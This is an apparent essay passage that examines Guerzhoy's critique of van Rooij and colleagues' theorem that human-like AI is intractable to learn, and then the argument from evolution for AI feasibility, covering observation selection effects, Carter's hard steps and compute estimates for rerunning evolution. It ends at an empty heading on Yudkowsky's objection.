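Michael Guerzhoy, a researcher at the University of Toronto, argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that D changes its meaning halfway through the proof. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning, D describes what people do. When they use M to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, D becomes the distribution supplied by that problem, which can be any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time. But a method might learn human behaviour well and fail on these other distributions, in which case it wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem, published a version of Guerzhoy's critique in 2026.

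The proof works if M has to learn from every such distribution, and Guerzhoy notes that the appendix describes M as learning "regardless of the distribution". But then the theorem is about learning arbitrary patterns, and computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some patterns are easy to compute but infeasible to learn. Van Rooij and colleagues need to show that every fast method fails on the human distribution, but they have shown only that each one fails on some distribution.

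This objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Human behaviour is highly structured. In Guerzhoy's example, a distribution of human chess moves has to reflect the rules of the game, which already excludes most of the distributions that a computer could sample. Van Rooij and colleagues say that Perfect-vs-Chance has "no special connection to human cognition". That wouldn't matter if they had shown that its hard cases occur in human behaviour, but they haven't.

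The theorem's generality about learning methods makes its missing assumption about the data easy to overlook. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch journal of language and literature, reports a talk in which van Rooij presented the result as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This generality is a strength, since the theorem would still apply to a new kind of neural network, but it doesn't make up for the missing assumption.

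Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would imply that some learnable tasks are intractable. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and neural networks have classified them well since 2012. Replacing "human-like AI" in the proof with "image recognition in ImageNet" changes none of the mathematics, so the proof would imply that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. Guerzhoy thinks it is remotely possible that engineers succeeded at an intractable problem with ImageNet, so he adds a task that is certainly easy. The proof would also imply that it is intractable to learn to sort images by whether their average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

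Learning can be tractable even when the input is large. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels at 24 bits per pixel takes about 1.2 million bits. A learner that had to consider all 2^1,200,000 possible images separately could never succeed. Networks learn to classify photographs because photographs have regularities, such as edges and textures, that make most of those possibilities irrelevant.

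Van Rooij and colleagues distinguish ImageNet, a narrow task with a fixed set of answers, from human vision, which works across every kind of situation. They could raise this distinction in reply, and a machine that labels photographs doesn't see as people do. But their proof doesn't use the distinction. Its hard cases have only two possible answers, and they are hard because the rule is hidden, not because finding it requires anything like general intelligence.

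The low standard for success also creates a problem for van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing AI systems fail to meet even that standard. Suppose the situation is a typed question and the behaviour is a 100-character reply. Almost every string of 100 characters is gibberish, so a random guess would practically never be something a person might write. Language models routinely write replies that a person might write. Their advantage over guessing may disappear as situations become more complex, but we would have to test the models to find out.

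### One case of a hard problem

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one about SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to decide whether they can all be satisfied at once. Nobody knows a method that always avoids a huge search. But if each condition mentions only two variables, as in "A is true or B is false", the problem is called 2-SAT and a computer can solve it quickly. Setting A to false forces B to be false, which may force another choice, and so on, so the computer soon finds out if a guess was bad. Someone who said that a particular SAT problem must be hard because SAT is NP-hard would be wrong if it was a 2-SAT problem.

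The jigsaw puzzle illustrates the same point. A method for assembling every possible jigsaw would have to work on a thousand plain white pieces, but a person assembling a picture of a harbour doesn't need that method. Human behaviour could resemble either puzzle, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to know which. He says nobody has shown that learning from human behaviour is tractable, either.

NP-hardness measures how the work grows across a whole family of problems for a method that must handle all of them, so complexity theory can't classify any single puzzle as intractable. For every jigsaw there exists a short list of where each piece goes, even if nobody has it, and anyone who followed it would finish quickly. Likewise, if an algorithm for human behaviour exists, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then so does a program that prints it. The practical difficulty in building a human-like machine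 is that nobody knows which program that is, and the theorem doesn't measure how hard it is to find.

### Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorems

A method can learn some patterns easily because it has the right inductive bias for them, yet do very badly on others. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learner is better than any other when averaged over every possible rule, with no rule assumed to be more likely than the rest. Suppose there are four possible situations and the right answer in each is yes or no, which allows 16 rules. A learner sees the right answers for three of the situations and has to predict the fourth. Two of the 16 rules fit what it has seen, and they give opposite answers for the fourth. If all the rules are equally likely, the learner will be right half the time, whatever method it uses.

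The Ingenia Theorem goes further than the no-free-lunch result because it applies even when a short, efficient program fits the data perfectly. That condition excludes most of the patternless rules that the no-free-lunch result depends on, yet learning is still intractable in the worst case. But both results concern a learner that must be prepared for too many possible functions. Guerzhoy notes that a good model exists for any particular computable function, even though no model is best for all of them.

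He gives convolutional neural networks as an example. These networks apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole image, so a network that learns to recognise an edge in one corner can recognise one anywhere. This design suits photographs, in which the same shapes appear in different places. It would be useless if the meaning of a shape changed unpredictably from one pixel to the next.

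Guerzhoy presents inductive bias as an obstacle to repairing the proof, not as the flaw in it. Van Rooij and colleagues let Ingenia use any method, so their theorem covers methods with every possible bias, and each of these fails on some distribution. But an engineer only needs a method that learns human behaviour, even if it fails on other data, such as encrypted messages. A repaired proof would have to show that no bias makes human behaviour feasible to learn. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find a suitable bias, but he knows of no proof that they can't.

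The fast-learning networks that Midler and Pan Vazquez bred show that the difficulty of learning depends on the learner as well as on the data. They don't show that a bias for all of human cognition can feasibly be found.

### Could the proof be repaired?

One possible repair is to argue that human behaviour is close enough to arbitrary for the proof to work. Guerzhoy says this would be a very interesting result, but would require a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. Saying that human behaviour is easy to sample isn't enough, because a computer can also easily sample strings of symbols that no person would ever produce.

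A more promising repair relies on people's ability to follow algorithms. Van Rooij and colleagues hold that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything that is computable. That person could, for example, compute a cryptographic hash function, which makes it infeasible to recover the input from the output. Records of people doing this would contain the kind of patterns the proof needs.

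Guerzhoy doubts that this would be enough. People have limited working memory, so they usually write down the intermediate steps of a long calculation. The pattern is much easier to learn if the training data include these steps, and the problem may become artificial if they don't. For example, no learner could predict messages encrypted with a secret key used only once, but we would learn little about human cognition from that. People also mostly follow algorithms that are already written down, and a learner could copy those from the same data.

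The theorem's low standard makes this repair even harder. An algorithm only has to beat chance on average over the situations in D. People rarely compute hash functions by hand, so a machine could fail in every situation where they do and still pass because of its behaviour in the others. If Van Rooij and colleagues instead required human-like behaviour in every situation, they would have a better chance of proving intractability, but the result would apply only to near-perfect imitation, which few engineers are trying to achieve.

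### Growth and the cost at a fixed size

Even if someone repaired the proof, it would not show how much computation it takes to learn human behaviour at the level of complexity that people actually deal with. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that AI-by-Learning may be solvable in practice when n is small, but they say that medium or large values of n would require astronomical resources. Their theorem implies only that the computation required eventually outgrows every polynomial, so it doesn't determine where "medium" begins.

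For example, n^(log₂ n) and 2ⁿ both outgrow every polynomial, so a problem that requires either number of steps is intractable in the technical sense. But n^(log₂ n) grows much more slowly. At n = 100 it comes to about 2 × 10¹³ steps, which the computer in the table would finish in a fiftieth of a millisecond, while 2ⁿ steps would take it 40,000 years. At n = 1,000, n^(log₂ n) steps would take about 25,000 years.

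The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in concluding that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. It argues that the theory's results mainly describe how deterministic, fully general solutions behave as problems grow arbitrarily large, but the Ingenia Theorem covers methods that use randomness and give only approximate answers. A repaired version of the theorem would be good evidence that some approaches won't scale. But the post is right that engineers need more than a result about growth to estimate the resources a particular project will require.

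People also have limited memory and attention, and no one lives long enough to encounter a situation of unlimited length. Van Rooij and colleagues treat human capacities as unbounded in principle, which can be a useful idealisation for a theory of language or reasoning. But engineers who want to match people only have to reach the complexity that people can handle. This might still take more resources than anyone has. However, van Rooij's position in Radboud University's news article is that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained" to reach human-level cognition. A theorem about how resource needs grow can't support that "never" without an estimate of the resources needed at human scale.

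### Would the theorem rule out evolution?

Natural selection produced human minds, so any theorem that implies this was impossible must be wrong. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, uses this point to question P ≠ NP, one of the assumptions behind arguments like van Rooij's. He argues that if minds are physical, and P ≠ NP would make it intractable to produce organisms with human-level language, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. The second option might involve an observation selection effect, since only a planet where it happened would have anyone to discuss it. Guerzhoy finds it easier to believe that P = NP, although few computer scientists believe it.

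But evolution could have produced human minds without P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event. It produced them once, in one set of environments, and one case of a hard problem may be easy, as Guerzhoy himself argues about SAT. Or this case may have taken a great deal of computation, but no more than a whole planet could carry out over hundreds of millions of years.

Ingenia also has to match behaviour that already exists, whereas evolution had no human behaviour to match. If a different intelligent species had evolved, its engineers would have defined D by that species' own behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues can therefore accept that evolution produced human minds without contradicting their theorem. But then they can't use the theorem against a rerun of evolution that produces some other kind of intelligence.

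Van Rooij and colleagues don't exempt evolution from complexity theory, either. They recommend formal analysis for assessing claims about what could have evolved, and cite *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, a 2020 paper that Rich, de Haan and van Rooij wrote with Mark Blokpoel. Valiant later analysed evolution as a restricted form of learning. Such work may well show that natural selection can't adapt organisms efficiently to every conceivable environment. But our ancestors only had to adapt to the environments they lived in, so we would again need to know whether those were among the hard cases.

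Children come much closer than evolution to doing what Ingenia does. A child sees a small, messy sample of human behaviour and within about twenty years behaves as people do. Van Rooij and colleagues count learning as part of cognition, and they say their theorem would hold even if all the computations in human cognition were tractable. But if human learning is tractable, then a tractable method for learning human behaviour already exists, at least for situations as complex as people can handle. For more complex situations, there is no human behaviour to match. In that case, the theorem can't be true of the human distribution.

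They could reply that a child doesn't learn human behaviour from scratch, because it inherits much of what it needs. That is surely true, but the theorem doesn't limit what a method may have built in. The reply also returns the dispute to evolution, and to the questions of how much of human cognition a child inherits and whether engineers can supply a substitute for it without repeating the process that produced it.

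## The argument that evolution's success shows human-level AI is feasible

Some researchers think evolution gives reason for optimism about human-level AI. Natural selection produced human intelligence without a plan or any understanding of brains, so people, who can plan and do understand a little about brains, should be able to produce it too, and much sooner. The argument is about AI that is human-level, not necessarily human-like.

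### Moravec's flight analogy

Moravec (1976) argues in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that evolution and engineering are alike because both search through possible designs with limited resources. Testing every combination of parts soon becomes hopeless. For example, 20 parts with ten options each allow 10²⁰ designs. If a designer can settle the parts in four separate groups of five, each group allows only 100,000 designs, or 400,000 in all. Moravec thought evolution had reduced its search in this way by building cells out of proteins, organs out of cells and animals out of organs. This works only if each group can be tested before the others exist, which in evolution means that every stage has to help the organism survive.

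Moravec concluded that designing something as good as a naturally evolved thing is "not an impossibly difficult task". This may be too strong as a general rule. Grass makes copies of itself out of air, water and soil, and no engineer has built a machine that can do the same. Engineers may build one someday, but we can't infer when from the existence of grass.

His analogy with flight has the same limitation. Birds, bats and insects showed that things heavier than air could fly, just as animals show that physical things can be intelligent. The analogy also suggests that engineers needn't copy nature closely, since aeroplanes don't flap their wings. But people watched birds for thousands of years before the first aeroplane flew in 1903.

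Moravec thought that AI researchers mainly lacked computing power, just as early aircraft designers had mainly lacked a powerful enough engine. He estimated that the standard research computer was about a million times too slow to match human vision, and that industry could close the gap in ten years, but it took more than three decades. Neural networks began to classify photographs well in 2012, on graphics chips of roughly the speed he had asked for, but they also needed better training methods and over a million labelled photographs.

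*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a set of notes from the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, doubts that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times faster. The notes also object to recommending neural networks on the grounds that animals have them, because "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". If anything, this objection helps the case for feasibility, since it implies that engineers could use designs that evolution could not reach.

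Moravec (1998) continued to emphasise hardware, calculating in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that the information-handling capacity of computers was growing about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems had during our evolution. But a faster computer still needs a program, and hardware growth doesn't show how hard that program is to find.

### From evolution to engineers

In 2010 David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence "mechanically and non-miraculously", and the second is that if evolution can do that, we can probably produce human-level AI within centuries. The word "non-miraculously" excludes extraordinary luck as well as divine help, so anyone who thinks human intelligence was a fluke would reject the first premise. Landgrebe and Smith's reply that evolution had no plan doesn't weaken the argument,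 because Chalmers treats the lack of a plan as a reason to expect people to be faster than evolution.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman split this argument in two, because "we can produce it" might refer to human ingenuity or to running an artificial version of evolution. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, call the version that relies on ingenuity the argument from problem difficulty:

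1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. Therefore engineers will produce human-level AI before too long.

"Non-hard" means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human intelligence, so most planets with life eventually produce it. Human intelligence would be hard to evolve if workable designs were so rare that evolution needed extraordinary luck to find one.

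The argument depends heavily on the inference that engineers can do what evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom say that support for this inference has to come from outside the argument, for instance from the record of AI research. They add that the argument would be unnecessary for someone who already believed engineers could solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution. Shulman's slides for a talk, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, give some grounds for optimism. People have mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, all of which are hard for evolution. Evolution had far more time and far larger populations, but people have theories and foresight. If foresight usually makes a search faster, the difficulty of evolving something sets an upper limit on the difficulty of engineering it. Shulman allows that the speed-up may vary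 between problems, and grass may be a case where there has been none.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms also claims that intelligence was non-hard to evolve, but it relies on computing power rather than clever engineering. It assumes that computers will soon be fast enough to carry out as much selection as our ancestors underwent. Shulman and Bostrom doubt this, because they estimate that a straightforward rerun of evolution would be out of reach even after another century of steady growth in computing power.

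Both versions also assume that intelligence was not hard to evolve. If it was hard, a faithful rerun might have to simulate an enormous number of planets before one produced anything intelligent.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

We can't infer that intelligence evolves easily from the fact that it evolved here. Even if it arises on only one life-bearing planet in ten billion, the inhabitants of that planet will find that evolution produced them. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

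The flight analogy fails here because nobody could have noticed the absence of intelligence. If flight had been too hard to evolve, people could still have existed and noticed that nothing flew, so the presence of birds is evidence that flight is not very hard to evolve. Shulman makes the same contrast between intelligence and biological sonar, which bats use to find insects.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this bias. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in their reference class, the group they compare themselves to. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), they should treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

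For example, suppose that a trillion planets have life, and that two hypotheses seem equally likely before we consider our own existence. The easy hypothesis is that intelligence arises on one in 10 of these planets, and the hard hypothesis is that it arises on one in 10 billion. Suppose also that every civilisation has the same number of members, whose observations are like ours, and that the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings.

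| | Easy: 1 planet in 10 | Hard: 1 planet in 10 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected civilisations | 100 billion | 100 |
| Share of observers who find that intelligence evolved on their planet | 100% | 100% |
| Probability under SSA | 50% | 50% |
| Probability under SIA | 99.9999999% | 0.0000001% |

SSA compares the shares, which are equal, so our existence doesn't favour either hypothesis. SIA multiplies each hypothesis's probability by its number of observers, and the easy hypothesis has a billion times as many. Even if other evidence had favoured the hard hypothesis by a million to one, SIA would still make the easy one a thousand times more likely.

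The selection effect works only if very many planets have life. If only 1,000 did, the chance that intelligence arose on at least one of them would be about 1 in 10 million under the hard hypothesis. Our existence would then be strong evidence against that hypothesis under either assumption. Nobody knows how many planets have life, but the observable universe contains more than 10²¹ stars, so the objection is serious.

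SIA would rescue the evolutionary argument, but it has an implication that is hard to accept. Anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must, under SIA, become certain that we live in one. Shulman and Bostrom note that some defenders of SIA accept such conclusions. SIA also favours explanations on which many civilisations arise but few ever travel between stars, rather than those on which intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence usually evolved very quickly, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet as old as ours, and if civilisations were common and spread easily, we would probably see signs of them.

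Under SSA, the conclusion depends more on the evidence. We can't use our existence to distinguish between the two hypotheses, but we can use other facts about life on Earth, provided that observers were not certain to find them.

### Crows, elephants and octopuses

Any observer is certain to find intelligence among its own ancestors, but is not guaranteed to find it in distant branches of the evolutionary tree. If complex cognition were a one-in-a-billion accident, we would expect to find it only in our own line.

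The last common ancestor of people and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large central nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Moravec described a film in which an octopus found a lobster inside a corked fishbowl. The octopus probed the bowl for a long time and repeatedly returned to its den, then came out, wrapped its arms around the bowl and pulled out the cork.

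Crows and people last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom mention Betty, a crow who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and appear to recognise themselves in mirrors.

The economist Brad DeLong quotes reporting on studies, published in 2025, of the pallium, the part of a bird's forebrain that performs many of the functions of the mammalian neocortex. Mature circuits in birds and mammals looked remarkably alike, but they developed at different times, in different orders and in different regions of the brain. This suggests that evolution arrived at similar circuits twice, which would be surprising if such circuits were extremely hard to find. Octopus brains look nothing like either, so there may also be more than one workable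 design.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolution could fairly easily get from a primitive nervous system to the brain of a crow or an elephant, but they give several reasons for caution. An octopus may solve problems by methods that don't scale up to human intelligence, just as a chess program can't be extended into a scientist. These animals' common ancestor may also have had some rare feature that made later intelligence possible. Similarly, eyes evolved many times, but all use proteins called opsins, which the animals' common ancestor already had. Nervous systems themselves may have evolved only once, although some biologists think comb jellies evolved theirs separately.

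Birds and mammals may also have shared some luck long after their lines separated. An asteroid helped wipe out the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago. If brains could grow much larger only after those dinosaurs died out, crows and elephants owe their intelligence to the same accident as people. Octopuses are better evidence on this point because they evolved in the sea among different competitors.

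### Carter's hard steps

The timing of evolution is another clue. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence had taken about as long to evolve as the planet's whole habitable period, to within a factor of about two. He saw no reason why these lengths of time should be related.

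Carter reasoned that if intelligence typically evolved in much less time than a planet stays habitable, we should have appeared on a younger Earth. If it typically took about that long, the match between the two times would be a coincidence. If it typically took far longer, most planets would never produce it, and the few that did would have to do so before they became uninhabitable. Carter thought this last explanation the most likely, so he concluded that intelligent life is rare.

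He supposed that evolution had to pass through one or more hard steps, each of which would take longer on average than the planet remains habitable. The chance of completing one such step within time t is roughly proportional to t. For n steps in a row, it is proportional to tⁿ. So among planets that complete all n steps within the habitable period T, the share that finish by time t is:

(t/T)ⁿ

For the Earth, t is about 4.5 billion years and T about 5.6 billion. With one hard step, 80% of successful planets would finish as early as ours did. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that with seven steps only 21% would. By the same formula, the share is about 1% with 20 steps and 3 in 10 billion with 100. So there were probably few hard steps, and most of what happened between them was ordinary selection that didn't require extraordinary luck.

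This method limits how many hard steps there could have been, but not how hard each one was. Hanson imagines someone who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, where we hear only about the successful attempts. One lock normally takes 10 hours on average and another takes 100, but in the successful attempts each takes about a quarter of an hour. The same would be true of a lock that normally took a million years. A single step in our past could therefore have been extremely unlikely.

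The timing also counts against intelligence being very easy to evolve. Shulman points out that if it were, it would probably have appeared in the first 1% of the Earth's habitable period.

### Were there any hard steps?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues argue in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) that there may have been no hard steps. They examine five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable.

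But an event can look unique for other reasons. The first lineage to succeed may have stopped later ones from getting started by taking all the available food and space. Or other lineages may have succeeded and then died out without leaving a trace. For example, plants can photosynthesise because an ancient cell took in a bacterium, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would almost certainly never have recognised them as a second case.

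Mills and colleagues also offer a reason why people arrived late even if none of the steps was improbable. People can live permanently only where the air has at least 53 to 59% as much oxygen as it does today, and the atmosphere didn't reliably contain that much until about 400 million years ago. Carter may therefore have started counting much too early. Land plants may survive for another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. On these figures, people appeared roughly 17 to 29% of the way through the period in which they could have lived, which isn't late.

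This explanation works only if the rise of oxygen was likely. Mills and colleagues think it may have been inevitable once photosynthesis evolved, but they accept that it could have been geological luck, and they don't claim to have refuted Carter. *Science Advances* published their paper in February 2025, and Smithsonian Magazine's coverage at the time, *Intelligent Life May Be More Likely to Exist on Other Planets*, quotes Mills as saying that hard steps "may not actually exist".

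Hanson, in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, grants that each known step could have been delayed until the environment was right. He objects that Mills and colleagues haven't explained why the steps are roughly evenly spaced, or why the gaps between them are about as long as the remaining habitable time. The hard-steps model predicts both. He also asks why we see no civilisations spreading across the sky if planets like ours commonly produce them.

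The spacing is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. His model predicts equal gaps only as an average over many planets. On any one planet, five hard steps would divide the habitable period into six very unequal parts, with the longest averaging about 41% of the period and the shortest about 3%. Mills and colleagues find that the gaps between their five candidates differ by a factor of only two or three, so the Earth's history is more regular than the model predicts. The absence of visible alien civilisations is a better objection, but it might mean that civilisations rarely spread beyond their home planets.

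For AI, the location of any hard steps in evolution matters more than their number. Engineers already have computers, so they don't need to reinvent photosynthesis or the cell. If evolution needed luck only for the biochemistry, human intelligence could be extremely rare in the universe and still be fairly easy to build. The need for luck weakens the evolutionary argument only if evolution needed some of it to find the design of the brain.

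### From ape to human

Carter's candidates included "the final breakthrough in cerebral development", presumably some change after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. We can't tell from other intelligent animals whether this change was easy, because none has reached human level.

Shulman's slides leave three possibilities open. Evolution may get from a simple worm to human intelligence fairly easily. The worm may have had a rare kind of nervous system that happened to scale up well, and octopuses, crows and people all inherited it. Or evolution may reach the intelligence of a crow or a chimpanzee easily but go further only by a fluke.

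The evolution of human-level intelligence may not have been a fluke, even though only one species on Earth has it. People have driven many other species to extinction and occupy the niche of the dominant tool-user. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if the first intelligent species usually prevents a second, most civilisations will find themselves alone on their planet even where intelligence evolves easily. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among hominins, and that people then eliminated their rivals.

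Neanderthals fit this suggestion, since their brains grew large separately from ours, but they are not conclusive evidence for it. They shared an ancestor with us less than a million years ago, so both species could have inherited the same unlikely earlier change. We are also unsure how closely their thinking resembled ours.

Mills and colleagues quote a comparative study that found no higher cognitive ability unique to humans "in a strict sense", because other animals have precursors of all of them. This makes a sudden leap to human cognition less plausible. However, a chimpanzee's gestures are far from language, and the existence of precursors doesn't show how hard it was to evolve the rest.

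The hard-steps model at least limits how many flukes there could have been. Suppose there were seven hard steps and evolution completed the last one recently. The other six could have happened at any time in the previous 4.5 billion years, so there is only about a 1% chance that any of them happened after the chimpanzee split, which Shulman and Bostrom put at 6 million years ago. They similarly infer that at most one hard step has occurred since then. If there were none, a machine with the general intelligence of an ape might be close to human level, and Shulman warns that engineers might then get little notice before human-level AI. But if there was one, we can't tell from its timing how unlikely it was.

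### Copying a lucky discovery

Some people think there was such a step, and that it makes designing human-level AI from scratch practically impossible. They treat design as a search for a program that scores highly on a measure of intelligence, and conjecture that the work grows exponentially with the program's length. If so, natural selection couldn't have been expected to finish the search either. But in a large enough universe it would succeed somewhere by luck, and intelligent observers would exist only where it had succeeded.

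A lucky step could have come at any time, which leaves unexplained why the abilities that distinguish people appeared so soon after it. The proposed answer is that intelligence has an easy part, which selection can improve gradually, and a hard part, which arises only by chance. Our ancestors had the easy part and a crude substitute for the hard one. Once the hard part appeared, selection quickly adapted everything else to work with it.

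If this is right, engineers should copy the hard part from the brain, either by working out how it functions or by simulating it neuron by neuron. They could then improve the easy part themselves. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem concerns learning from human behaviour, so it wouldn't rule this out. Copying wouldn't need luck either, since every child's brain grows the hard part from its genes.

The case for the view is weak. It relies on designing intelligence being similar to problems known to be hard in complexity theory, which nobody has proved. Even if the work does grow exponentially, that doesn't show how much is needed for a program of human ability, and the same gap weakens van Rooij and colleagues' argument. Nobody has identified the hard part in a brain either. Supporters can say it evolved in the nervous system of an ancient worm or within the last few million years, so evidence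 from other animals can't easily count against the view.

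## How much computation it would take to rerun evolution

Rerunning evolution would mean repeating the search that produced the brain, which engineers could skip by copying the brain instead. The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on the assumption that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat that search. Researchers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition, multiplication or similar step on two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these steps per second.

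### Counting neurons

The usual method multiplies three numbers:

Total FLOP = neurons alive at one time × FLOP/s per neuron × seconds of evolution

Shulman and Bostrom count neurons because an evolutionary algorithm has to score every candidate, and scoring usually takes more computation than any other step. Scoring an animal's intelligence would probably mean simulating its brain as it grows and learns. They leave out the roughly 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells alive today because engineers don't need to evolve the cell again. They also cite Eric Baum's argument that some developments useful for AI, in the way genomes are organised, came before nervous systems, which would mean their count starts too late.

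There are about 10¹⁹ insects in the world. Shulman and Bostrom generously give each one the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which makes 10²⁴, and multiply by ten to cover all other animals. They then suppose that a computer has to simulate these 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years of evolution and finish within one year, so it must run a billion times faster than life did. The cost of each neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes:

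| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s to finish in a year | Total FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1–10 | 10³⁴–10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ – 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 10⁹–10¹⁰ | 10⁴³–10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ – 4 × 10⁵¹ |

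Shulman and Bostrom give the required speed as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The top of that range matches their inputs, but the bottom seems to be a mistake, because their least demanding model requires 10³⁴. A speed of 10³¹ would be enough only if the simulation used one operation per neuron every 17 minutes.

The correction strengthens their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and they estimated that computers became ten times faster every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would make them 10¹⁵ times faster, reaching 10³¹ FLOP/s. That would just about match the low end they stated, but it is a thousand times too slow for the corrected one.

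### The hominin share

Shulman and Bostrom don't work out how much of the total belongs to hominins, but their figures are enough for a rough calculation. They put the human population before farming at under 10 million, with under 10¹¹ neurons each, so at most 10¹⁸ neurons were alive at once. The 2.4 million years of *Homo* come to 7.6 × 10¹³ seconds. With the very simple neuron model, the hominin share is at most:

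10¹⁸ × 1,000 × 7.6 × 10¹³ ≈ 8 × 10³⁴ FLOP

That is about one four-billionth of the same model's figure for all animals. This estimate may be somewhat low because human neurons have unusually many connections. If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a commonly used figure, the hominin share is ten times larger but still a tiny part of the total.

So this period would take by far the least computation to rerun, but only for someone who already had a working simulation of an early hominin.

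### Cotra's evolution anchor

In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable foundation, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to report on when human-level AI would arrive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, by the blogger Scott Alexander. Cotra's draft forecasts "transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It uses six quantities from biology as guesses, or anchors, for the computation needed to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, summarises them as follows:

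| Anchor | Where the figure comes from | Median FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network as powerful as a brain, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
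| Genome | The same brain power, with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that all six figures are far too low.

Sempere's *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) quotes the derivation of the last figure. Cotra assumes that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one was like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP/s. Together they perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds. Today's roughly seven billion people add 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, nearly as much as those animals, but there were no people for almost all of evolutionary history.

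The arithmetic is right apart from some rounding. Cotra dates the first neurons to 600 million years ago, which is nearer 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, but a factor of two hardly matters when estimates of the nematode population range from 10²⁰ to 10²².

Cotra's total is close to the lowest of Shulman and Bostrom's. This agreement only weakly supports either estimate, because both project rough counts of the animals alive today back over hundreds of millions of years.

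Almost none of the animals in either count were our ancestors. Insects and nematodes belong to branches that separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. Including them makes sense if nobody running the simulation could tell in advance which branch would become intelligent, or if our ancestors needed the other branches as food and competition. But a rerun that could abandon unpromising branches early would need far less computation.

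### Yudkowsky's objection

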